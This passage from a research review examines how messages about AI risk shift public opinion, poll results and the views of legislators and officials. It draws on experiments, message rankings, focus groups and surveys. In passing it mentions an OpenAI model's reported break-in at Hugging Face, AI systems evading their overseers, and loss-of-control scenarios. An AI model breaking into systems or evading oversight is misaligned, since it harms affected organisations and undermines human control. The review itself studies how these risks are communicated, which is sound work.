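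Hou and colleagues infer that substance matters more than style. The experiment does not quite establish this, because they compared people who read about catastrophe only with those people's own earlier answers, and people may answer differently the second time because they have guessed what the researchers expect. Still, if the choice between "think" and "mechanism" did not affect people who spent 38 minutes on questions and articles, it is unlikely to sway them in a newspaper.

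Other changes of style may matter more. Ward and her collaborators found that stories about one victim raised concern more than statistics about the same harm, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. But they warn in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* that vividness can go too far, and they think the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so with nuclear power.

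Support is a separate outcome from concern, and a climate experiment suggests that a story can fail to increase it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), some people read an AI-written letter in the voice of a future person or a future child, and others read a factual message. The letters did not significantly raise support for climate policies or willingness to donate. The estimated increases in the share willing to donate were three and four percentage points, with a margin of error of about six, so a modest benefit is possible. The letters may also have had less to add than they would for AI, because climate change already has vivid, well-known victims. *The As-If Machine* (2026) goes further by having people help write a scenario about themselves.

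### Articles about nearer harms

The amount that people read seems to matter. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), some Americans read a single sentence saying that AI is dangerous and could end humanity. Among them, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a positive one. Pictures of menacing robots from films had no effect. This is some evidence against the worry that *Terminator* images discredit the subject, but the images didn't make people more cautious either.

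In a 2025 paper, Palm and colleagues reported a survey of more than 3,000 Americans conducted in May 2024. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, while others read one on its risks to jobs, health care, education and privacy. Compared with people who read neither article, those who read about the risks expected AI's effects to be worse by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while those who read about the benefits expected them to be better by only 0.40. The risk article also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21.

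These estimates may be a little too high. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in the sample. The article also combined several harms, so it is unclear which of them caused the effect.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave each of 2,142 Americans a short text on AI's environmental harms, a text on its environmental benefits, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read about the harms rated AI's effect on the environment 29 points lower than people who read no text, and those who read about the benefits rated it 21 points higher. Citing a scientist rather than a journalist in the text made almost no difference.

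Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by only 5 points after the negative text, while the positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. The positive text had described exactly that kind of technology, but the negative text discussed AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that support rose more when the text matched the policy. If they are right, a speaker who wants a particular law should describe the harm it would prevent. Soares's objection to using deepfakes as an argument for limits on superintelligence is similar.

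However, people in the same experiment who read about AI's electricity use also became more pessimistic, by 11 points, about what AI will do to humanity in general. So worry about a near-term harm can spread to AI as a whole, as Trippenbach and colleagues expect. This is not enough to support their strategy, because the researchers did not ask about catastrophic risks or policies to prevent them. Someone who had just read about power stations could have taken "humanity in general" to mean jobs or the climate.

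### A lecture and a pilot study

A longer argument in person might have more effect than a page of text. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. The question was about the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

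People gave their estimates by choosing a range, such as 40–60% or 60–80%. The median answer moved up one range, so its midpoint rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, gave a median of 5%. People who attend an evening lecture with that title are likely to be interested already. The study had no control group, about half of the 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The study provides good evidence that the event changed some minds, but little evidence of how the general public would respond.

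The average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard only a little about the subject, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, though only two of them changed their estimates.

Noah Wilson instead tested short readings in a pilot study of 100 people, 20 of whom were friends and relatives. Each person read one of four texts: a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of why AI might pursue goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence or a story about gradually losing control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they had become more concerned. That figure is a very poor measure of persuasion, because Wilson asked people how the text had changed their concern instead of measuring their concern before and after. The story scored highest and the explanation of literal goals lowest,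 but differences of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). The study had no comparison group that read something else, so it can't show that reading the texts had a moderate impact, as Wilson concludes from a statistic for the spread between the four texts.

### How large the effects are, and whether they lead to action

The experiments used different scales, so one rough way to compare them is to express each change as a percentage of the scale's full range.

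| Experiment | What people read or did | Change in the belief concerned | Change in support for regulation or in priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five extinction headlines | 6–7% | Not in the main text |
| Coleman and colleagues | Considered the loss of a city first | 6% | 1.7%, not significant |
| Palm and colleagues | An article on AI's risks | 13% | 3.5% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | A text on AI's environmental costs | 15% | 2.7% |

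Hoes and Gilardi measured belief in AI's capability to cause a catastrophe on the five-point scale. Coleman and colleagues measured the average probability people required before making extinction the top priority. Texts about present harms changed beliefs roughly twice as much as extinction headlines did, but the difference can't be attributed to subject alone because the texts also differed in length and the questions in difficulty. For example, someone who has just read that AI uses as much electricity as a country is almost certain to say that it is bad for the environment.

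The messages tested by Palm and colleagues changed beliefs about four times as much as they changed support for regulation, and those tested by Brodeur and colleagues about five times as much. Support may have had less room to rise because people already favoured regulation. In the environmental experiment, the control group's average support was 42 on a scale from −100 to 100. An advocate who measures only how worried people become will overestimate how much a message increases support for regulation.

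Whether support leads to action is even harder to predict. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on a range of issues. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes were not correlated with their effects on behaviour. The study tested conversations rather than articles, and the issues did not include AI risk. Still, the result is a reason not to choose messages by their effect on attitude ratings, and a stronger reason not to choose them by which ones respondents rank as most compelling.

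Among the experiments on AI risk and extinction, only Hoes and Gilardi list a real action, signing a petition, among their outcomes. Roniger asked about intentions, such as seeking information or using AI less, as did Brodeur and colleagues. None of the experiments reports following up with participants days or weeks later. A single session cannot show whether effects fade overnight, which would make them matter little to an election, or build up over many articles, in which case even small effects could matter a lot. Trippenbach and colleagues credit documentaries such as *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Blackfish* with mobilising the public, but a film comes with months of publicity and discussion that no survey reproduces.

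The surveys by Hoes and Gilardi and by Palm and colleagues took place in the first half of 2024, when many participants were probably reading about these risks for almost the first time. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard the arguments before changed their views least. If the public is similar, the same headlines would change fewer minds in late 2026.

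## Message rankings, focus groups and opinion polls on AI risk

A good experiment on AI messages needs a control group and often thousands of participants. Campaigners can choose messages more cheaply by asking people which ones they find convincing. Pollsters also ask people directly what they fear from AI, what they want the government to do and how much they care. The answers depend a good deal on which other messages, policies or problems people are given for comparison.

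### Eighteen messages about AI

Much of the case for talking about jobs and children instead of extinction comes from Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

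This method is called *best-worst scaling*. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Scores range from −1, for a message that everyone always picks as worst, to 1, for one that everyone always picks as best. Because people have to choose between messages, the method avoids a common problem with ratings, where some people give every worthy message nine out of ten.

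Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and all three scored about equally, so the result did not depend on the wording of a single message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract describes it as the lowest theme in every demographic group, but it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

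One message on mental health was a one-sentence story in which the speaker recalled an AI that was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The message scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. This is only weak evidence against the advice to tell stories, because the story named nobody and gave almost no detail.

If the therapist message alone could determine where mental health ranked, unlucky wording could also have lowered the ranking of existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its style, but with three messages per theme, it is hard to tell a weak theme from a few weak messages.

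### Why the favourite message may not persuade

Best-worst scores only show how messages compare with each other. Respondents pick one best message and one worst in every question, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero. A score above or below zero therefore doesn't show whether a message changes anyone's mind.

Suppose 100 people see four messages together and pick the best and worst. In a separate experiment, four other groups each read only one of the messages and then say whether they support an AI safety law. Without any message, 60% would support it. All the numbers are invented.

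| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score | Support for the law after reading only this message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 5 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Children | 35 | 10 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Weapons | 10 | 25 | −0.15 | 61% |
| Extinction | 5 | 60 | −0.55 | 66% |

In this hypothetical example, nearly everyone already agrees with the jobs message, so it ranks first but changes nobody's mind. Most people find the extinction message far-fetched and rank it last, but it persuades six people in every hundred who had never considered the danger. A campaign that relied on the ranking would choose the only message with no effect. Real messages may behave differently, and the popular ones may often be persuasive too, but the ranking cannot show whether they are.

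Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But nobody in the survey had the chance to sign anything, so the result depends on how well people can predict what would make them act. In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. So jobs, the theme that came first in the ranking, may be a poor one for getting people to contact a politician.

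The ranking also separates themes that look alike when people consider them one at a time. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, 60% about its effect on relationships, and around 60% about losing control of AI, which is close to existential risk but not the same. People can evidently be about equally worried by several dangers and still clearly prefer one message about them. A ranking is most useful to a campaigner whose leaflet will compete with other leaflets about AI.

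All four authors have a professional interest in the subject. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue that the public must be mobilised, and present the ranking as validation of the strategy they recommend. They want governments to prevent catastrophic risks, so they have no obvious motive to make those risks look unimportant. But they wrote the extinction messages while arguing that such messages fail, and someone who believed in them might have written better ones. The comparison would be fairer if Soares, who favours talking about extinction, wrote the messages for that theme.

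### Do people avoid the subject of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages partly by *terror management theory*. In this theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more firmly to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a blunt message, such as the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may attract attention and then provoke this defence. They also suggest that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with such messages, and that people who work on AI safety are unusual in being able to.

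They admit that they have no direct evidence of this happening with AI, and their own results fit the theory badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. So did messages about children, although focus group participants repeatedly brought up the suicides of Adam Raine and of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, and few reminders of death can be worse for a parent. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also count against the theory, because people who read extinction headlines took the risk more seriously.

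A defender of the theory could reply that parents can protect a child and governments can deter a war, whereas nobody feels able to do anything about an AI takeover. People might also accept the argument when a researcher asks about it and then avoid the subject for months, which a single survey would miss.

Disbelief is a simpler explanation, since nuclear weapons and unhappy teenagers exist but no AI has ever taken over a country. A speaker should leave extinction out if people can't bear to think about it, but should give them evidence if they find it implausible.

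### Replacing a warning with an incident

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 offer some support for the second explanation. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of *dial tests*, in which people listening to a script turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the reactions of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

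In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script's reason for taking catastrophic risks seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them while running companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, details of the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face had become public, and Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

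Engagious placed the break-in in the middle of a longer argument. The script began with present problems, such as job losses, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described the break-in, moved on to catastrophes that people or AI systems might cause, and ended with proposed regulations. ControlAI recommends a similar order. The catastrophes were no less deadly in the second script, so if participants had rejected the first because it reminded them of death, they should have rejected the second too.

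The evidence is weak, however. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their dial scores, and it had no control group. It did not try the same material in a different order, so nobody knows whether the present problems had to come first. The second script also made other changes, acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which participants liked much better. The news had also changed between the rounds. People in a focus group hear one another's reactions, so a few horrified participants can affect the rest.

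Even if the incident persuaded them, it may not have changed what they wanted the government to do. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the final argument included government testing of AI systems, a duty on companies to report worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific measures. A campaigner who only wants people to support a kill switch may only need to describe it. The incident would matter more if fear makes people rank the issue higher or act on it, but Engagious did not report on either.

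Distrust may help explain why the warnings from company heads failed. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But that 74% must include many liberals, and the liberals in the focus groups found the warnings fairly convincing.

### Removing the speaker's name

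Researchers can also study the effect of a speaker by hiding who is speaking. Toscano and Stone (2026) did this in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in six states. Voters read statements by five public figures in random order, without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed.

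The most popular statement came from Pope Leo XIV, who called on people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment and to reflect justice and reverence for life in their systems. 60% of voters agreed with it. 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and serves a rich and powerful elite. Altman's prediction that AI would speed up science and greatly improve people's lives received 38%, and the White House adviser David Sacks's call to cut red tape and help American companies win received 35%. The investor Marc Andreessen's description of AI development as a moral obligation ranked last, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

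None of the statements mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the test cannot show how such warnings compare with these themes. It also doesn't show that moral language persuades people. The Pope's statement may have done well because almost anyone can agree that engineers should have good judgment, including people who oppose every proposed law on AI. Hawley made a much stronger accusation, and fewer than half of voters agreed with it.

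Altman's result is perhaps the most useful to compare with the focus groups. Only 18% of voters disagreed with his optimistic statement when they did not know who had made it. People may distrust AI executives and still like some of what they say. If Toscano and Stone had shown the names to half of the voters, they could have measured how much each name raised or lowered agreement. Researchers could test warnings about catastrophe the same way, attributing one sentence to a company head, a scientist, a general or nobody.

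### When a poll offers a different alternative

A poll can make a policy look more or less popular by changing what people compare it with. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. When voters were asked to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative to an identically worded ban was to allow data centres with safeguards, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the safeguards.

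Support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's varied even more, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Someone who wants to halt the development of superintelligence could cite the first figure, and an AI company that prefers standards could cite the second. Both figures describe the same voters, many of whom prefer a ban to no regulation but prefer safety standards to a ban.

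Other pollsters have asked about data centres without offering an alternative. Gallup's Jeffrey Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having one built locally, including 48% who are strongly opposed. Some of this opposition may be conditional, since the AI Policy Institute's result suggests that perhaps a third of people who would ban data centres outright could change their minds if offered rules.

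The safeguards in that question included protection against extreme risks, which is relevant to the hope that anger about local problems will lead to rules against catastrophe. But they also included security standards, transparency and retraining for workers, and voters may have cared only about the retraining. A poll that asked about each safeguard separately could test this.

The AI Policy Institute also asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. This is weaker evidence that wording affects support, because the questions concerned different proposals, and five asked people to choose between two approaches while three asked whether they supported a single proposal.

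| Question | Support for oversight | Support for the alternative, or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal testing for national security | 59% | 23% |

The highest of these figures is partly due to the options people were given. The option of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option of no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal uses on AI users, which few people would choose. The institute obtained even higher figures, between 82% and 86%, when it asked people whether they agreed with statements such as a call for a guaranteed off switch. That format tends to inflate support, because some people agree with almost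 any reasonable-sounding statement.

Voters favoured oversight by at least five to two in all eight questions, so its popularity does not depend on one particular wording. The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, but Quinnipiac University found similar support. In its national poll, 86% of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A campaigner can safely say that most Americans want AI companies to follow safety rules, but an exact percentage is hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

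### What people fear, and how little the belief has changed

In the same poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Slightly more than half of these were very concerned, and the rest were somewhat concerned. People can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen even if they think it unlikely, so the figure is consistent with the low probabilities people give when asked to estimate the chance of extinction.

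Quinnipiac University also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous AI for 33%. This agrees with the message ranking, in which messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. A speaker may find it easier to convince people that a terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen than that an AI could decide to make one. However, the two dangers need partly different laws. Checking who buys dangerous biological materials would not stop an AI system that evades its overseers without using such materials.

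Respondents could pick only one answer, so those who chose misuse may also have been concerned about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another September poll in which most Americans said they worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same share as gave that answer to the same question in August 2025. Between the two polls, Soares and Yudkowsky published their book, an AI broke into Hugging Face, and Hubinger made his forecast. The polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, the earliest from 2023, used different questions but produced similar figures.

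One possible explanation is that nearly everyone open to the idea had accepted it by 2025, so later warnings had few people left to convince. Another is that many people hadn't noticed the warnings, like the focus-group participants who had never heard of the Hugging Face incident. But 69% of Americans in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People who already believed in the danger may also have become more certain of it or more worried, which a question about agreement would not measure.

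Other attitudes have changed somewhat more. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but the three-point rise from 36% in August could easily be chance.

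People agree much more about the pace of development. In the September poll, 55% thought slowing it down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Most people do not want to stop it altogether. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

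### Where AI ranks among other problems

All these figures come from questions that mention AI. To measure salience, a pollster has to let respondents choose other problems instead, and the least suggestive way to do that is to offer no list. Gallup asks American adults every month what they think is the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 people by telephone and let them answer in their own words.

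The published results of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* have no separate category for AI. The nearest is the advancement of computers and technology, which reached 1% in April, August and September 2026 and rounded to zero in every other month from January. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "unemployment" instead. But even if everyone who named unemployment was thinking of AI, the two categories together would have stayed below 4% all year. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership.

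Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*. In July, they asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The economy came first with 29%, and fewer than 4% named AI.

AI looks far more important when pollsters include it in a list of issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said in the autumn that AI was very important to their vote, but it ranked only eleventh out of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. In an AP-NORC poll described in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority.

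| Poll in 2026 | Question | Result for AI | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Name the country's most important problem | 1% for all technology | Government, 30% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| National Herald, October | Should this be a high priority for Congress? | About 40% | Living costs, about 80% |
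| Pew Research Center, October | Is this very important to your vote? | 44% | Economy, 84% |

The gap between 1% and 44% comes from how the question was asked. A person can call ten issues very important, but few people name more than one or two unprompted. People can therefore quote the 44% to argue that AI has become a major political issue, or the 1% to dismiss it. AI's rank among issues is more informative than either number, and it is low in all four polls.

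This complicates the idea that public opinion on AI was transformed in 2026. AI already ranked low in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, and in September 2026 hardly anyone named it as the country's main problem. The questions differ, and the polls that offered a list of issues give no figure for 2025, so AI may have moved up somewhat. Some of Gallup's September interviews probably took place before Hubinger's warning, because they began at the start of the month. But there is no sign of the large rise in salience that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. Senior congressional staff seem to have noticed. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of them put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues.

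Data centres may be an exception. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, including 43% who dislike such leaders a lot, while only 8% like them. A politician can lose votes over a data centre even if few voters would call AI the country's main problem.

Democrats and Republicans also differ more on how important AI is to them than on whether to regulate it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. But in Pew's survey, AI was very important to the vote of 54% of people who preferred Democratic candidates and only 34% of those who preferred Republicans. Republican politicians therefore risk less with their own voters by ignoring AI than Democratic politicians do, even though most Republican voters want them to regulate it.

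In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, a much larger share than for any of the other 11 policy areas in the survey. Still, 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey thought AI would become a more important political issue.

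## Experiments and surveys with legislators and officials

Legislators write AI laws and officials carry them out, so persuading a few of them may matter more than persuading thousands of voters. Legislators and officials may also react differently from voters. They compare programmes as part of their job, which could make them more sensitive to scale, and they hear so many appeals that a sad story may have little effect on them. Researchers struggle to test this because most of the legislators and officials they invite never reply.

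### How federal officials value larger programmes

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies what hypothetical government programmes were worth. Most held senior posts, and all of them produced, interpreted or used evidence about programmes in their work. Each read six short descriptions, for example of a programme providing care for people with Alzheimer's disease. Three features varied at random:

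- how many people the programme reached
- whether it changed the outcome that matters, such as people's health, or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement
- how long the effect lasted.

Toma and Bell multiplied these into a single measure of impact. Suppose a programme reaches a million people, gets 10% of them to click on an advertisement, and 1% of those who click benefit for a year. Its impact is 1,000 person-years. The better versions of each programme had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest. The officials picked the highest cost at which they would fund each one, from a list that ran from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

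The elasticity of their valuations with respect to impact was 0.33, so they valued a programme with a hundred times the impact only about 4.6 times as much (100^0.33). The journal version, Toma and Bell (2024), gives the same elasticity. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government office that ran the survey, reports a 90% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45 in its summary, *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*. Doubling the impact raised the value by about 26% (2^0.33 is about 1.26), not by 33% as the summary states.

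In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, so a hundredfold rise in impact multiplied the value by about 2.6. The gap between officials and the public could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). Officials also did not seem more sensitive than the public to the number of people reached, the feature closest to a death toll. Their elasticity for this feature was 0.24, and the public's was 0.32.

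The officials responded most to how long an effect lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58. This pattern may not hold for permanent effects such as extinction, because the programmes' effects lasted between a few days and a few years, and the public showed no special interest in duration. If it does hold, it might be worth telling officials that extinction is permanent as well as that it would kill billions.

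Officials' weak response to impact may be partly reasonable, because departments have limited budgets and an official may gain something from launching a programme whatever its size. The price list also had a ceiling. The median valuation was $3 million, and an official who valued a low-impact programme at that amount would have needed a $3 billion option to give a proportional value to one with a thousand times the impact.

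The sample probably overstates how sensitive officials in general are to impact. Only 13% of those invited took part, and many had been told that they were chosen for their involvement in evaluating programmes. On the other hand, as the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* points out, the experiment captured first impressions, whereas real funding decisions can take months. It also left out political pressure. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which wants people to pay more attention to how much good their money does, helped fund the work, but Toma and Bell had registered their analysis in advance.

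### Two ways to make scale count

Toma and Bell then tried two ways of making the judgment easier. In one, officials saw two versions of the same programme on one screen. In the other, each price on the list came with the yearly cost per person helped, which officials could have calculated from the description.

| How people saw the programme | Officials' elasticity | Rise in value for 100 times the impact | Public's elasticity | Rise in value for 100 times the impact |
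|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | 4.6 times | 0.21 | 2.6 times |
| With the cost per person | 0.53 | 11.5 times | 0.38 | 5.8 times |
| Beside another version | 0.59 | 15 times | 0.46 | 8.5 times |
| With both aids | Not tested | Not tested | 0.60 | 16 times |

If the officials had not cared about impact, neither aid should have made much difference. Toma and Bell conclude that part of the problem is the difficulty of turning facts about a programme into a sum of money. According to the World Bank's summary, when members of the public predicted how much people's valuations would change if impact rose tenfold, the most common answer was ten times. Because respondents were predicting what other people would do, their answers are better evidence that they underestimated the problem than of what they thought a programme ought to be worth.

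Both aids worked mainly by making weak programmes look worse. Toma and Bell's estimates imply that the side-by-side view cut the value officials placed on the weakest version by about 85% and barely changed the value they placed on the best. Similarly, teaching people about the identified-victim effect reduced gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to anyone else. Presenting an extinction risk beside a smaller danger may persuade an official to spend less on the smaller danger, but not necessarily to spend more on preventing extinction.

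The comparison also gave officials only a crude sense of scale. One of the two programmes on the screen was always the best version, and they readily saw that it was better, but they distinguished much less between versions with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of its impact. This is consistent with people being able to rank two options without sensing how much their impacts differ.

Officials who had used either aid were no more sensitive to impact when they next judged a programme without it. A campaigner would therefore have to put the comparison in the document the official reads when deciding, because a seminar on scope insensitivity the month before would probably not help.

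For AI, a cost per person could come from Shulman and Thornley's estimates, under which their package of measures against catastrophes would cost about $2.2 million for each American life it is expected to save. But Toma and Bell told the officials in their experiment to assume that each programme would work exactly as described. An official who doubts that the package would lower the risk at all has no reason to trust the $2.2 million figure.

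Familiarity seems to matter too. Officials who judged programmes from their own policy area were more sensitive to impact than those who judged programmes from other areas. Toma and Bell did not assign officials to these groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, few officials have worked on anything like an AI catastrophe, so their sensitivity to its scale may well be lower than 0.33.

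### What local officials look for in evidence

In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos tested a wider range of facts with 1,713 US city and county employees (*What policymakers want*, 2026). Each saw tables describing two hypothetical programmes on housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, and said which, if either, they would recommend. The tables covered 15 features, including effect size, cost, quality of evidence and local politics, and the details varied at random.

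The size of the effect mattered most. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none. This does not show that they responded to scale better than the federal employees did, because the measures differ. People could strongly prefer a large effect to none and still hardly distinguish large from enormous.

The wording of the effect also mattered. Programmes with large effects gained more than 10 points when the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or a statistical unit. An AI law that lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% can likewise be described as halving the risk or as lowering it by one percentage point. Both are true, and halving sounds better. But an official who hears only that the risk was halved cannot tell whether it started at 2% or two in a million, so an honest speaker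 would also give the starting figure.

The quality of the evidence hardly affected recommendations. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could be chance, and increasing the sample from 20 to 5,000 people added 3.2. Officials even thought the evidence was better when a programme's effect was larger and nothing else had changed. Campaigners could exploit this by promising enormous benefits, and so could companies that want AI left unregulated.

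Nobody can report a measured effect for a law against AI takeover, because no takeover has happened. Campaigners can say more about practical matters. Favourable politics, such as a supportive council, added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics, and being able to use existing staff, budgets or programmes added 5.4. For an AI bill, campaigners could tell a legislator which agency could run the safety tests and who already supports them.

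These results come from a small and unusual fraction of local government. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 people, and 0.7% took part. Among those who stated a party preference, Democrats far outnumbered Republicans. Only about 43 participants held elected office, so the results apply much more to staff who run programmes than to politicians who vote on them.

### One patient against a complaint rate

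The most direct test of how elected politicians respond to stories versus statistics comes from Chile. In *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, Cruz (2025) surveyed about 300 officials, most of them in local government. They read about Jorge, who had just been treated at a public hospital. In one version, he had a terrible experience and would never return, but only about 1% of patients complained. In the other, he was delighted, but about 20% of patients complained.

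The officials rated the hospital at 4.3 out of 10 after the bad story and 6.8 after the good one, so Jorge's experience outweighed a twentyfold difference in complaints. When 1,325 ordinary Chileans took the same test, they reacted in much the same way. If anything, the bad story affected the officials slightly more, since the public rated the hospital at 4.8 after the same story.

The design cannot support Cruz's conclusion that politicians ignore statistics. The story and the complaint rate always changed together, so the result shows only that the story had more influence. The complaint rates were also hard to judge. Cruz notes that about 17% of Chilean patients are dissatisfied with their treatment, so an official who knew this could regard a 20% complaint rate as normal. Jorge's reactions in the story, by contrast, were extreme, and every official read about him before seeing the statistic.

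In another test, officials read either one man's complaint about the tax service or the percentage of users who complained, then answered unrelated questions. Those who read about the man remembered more, scoring an average of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.59 for those who read the percentage. Memory could matter a good deal in politics, because months may pass between a briefing and a vote. Cruz also cites research by Graeber and colleagues in which the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs shrank by 73% within a day, while that of a story shrank by 32%. This longer-lasting effect may be the best reason to tell a legislator a story, and experiments that end after ten minutes would not measure it.

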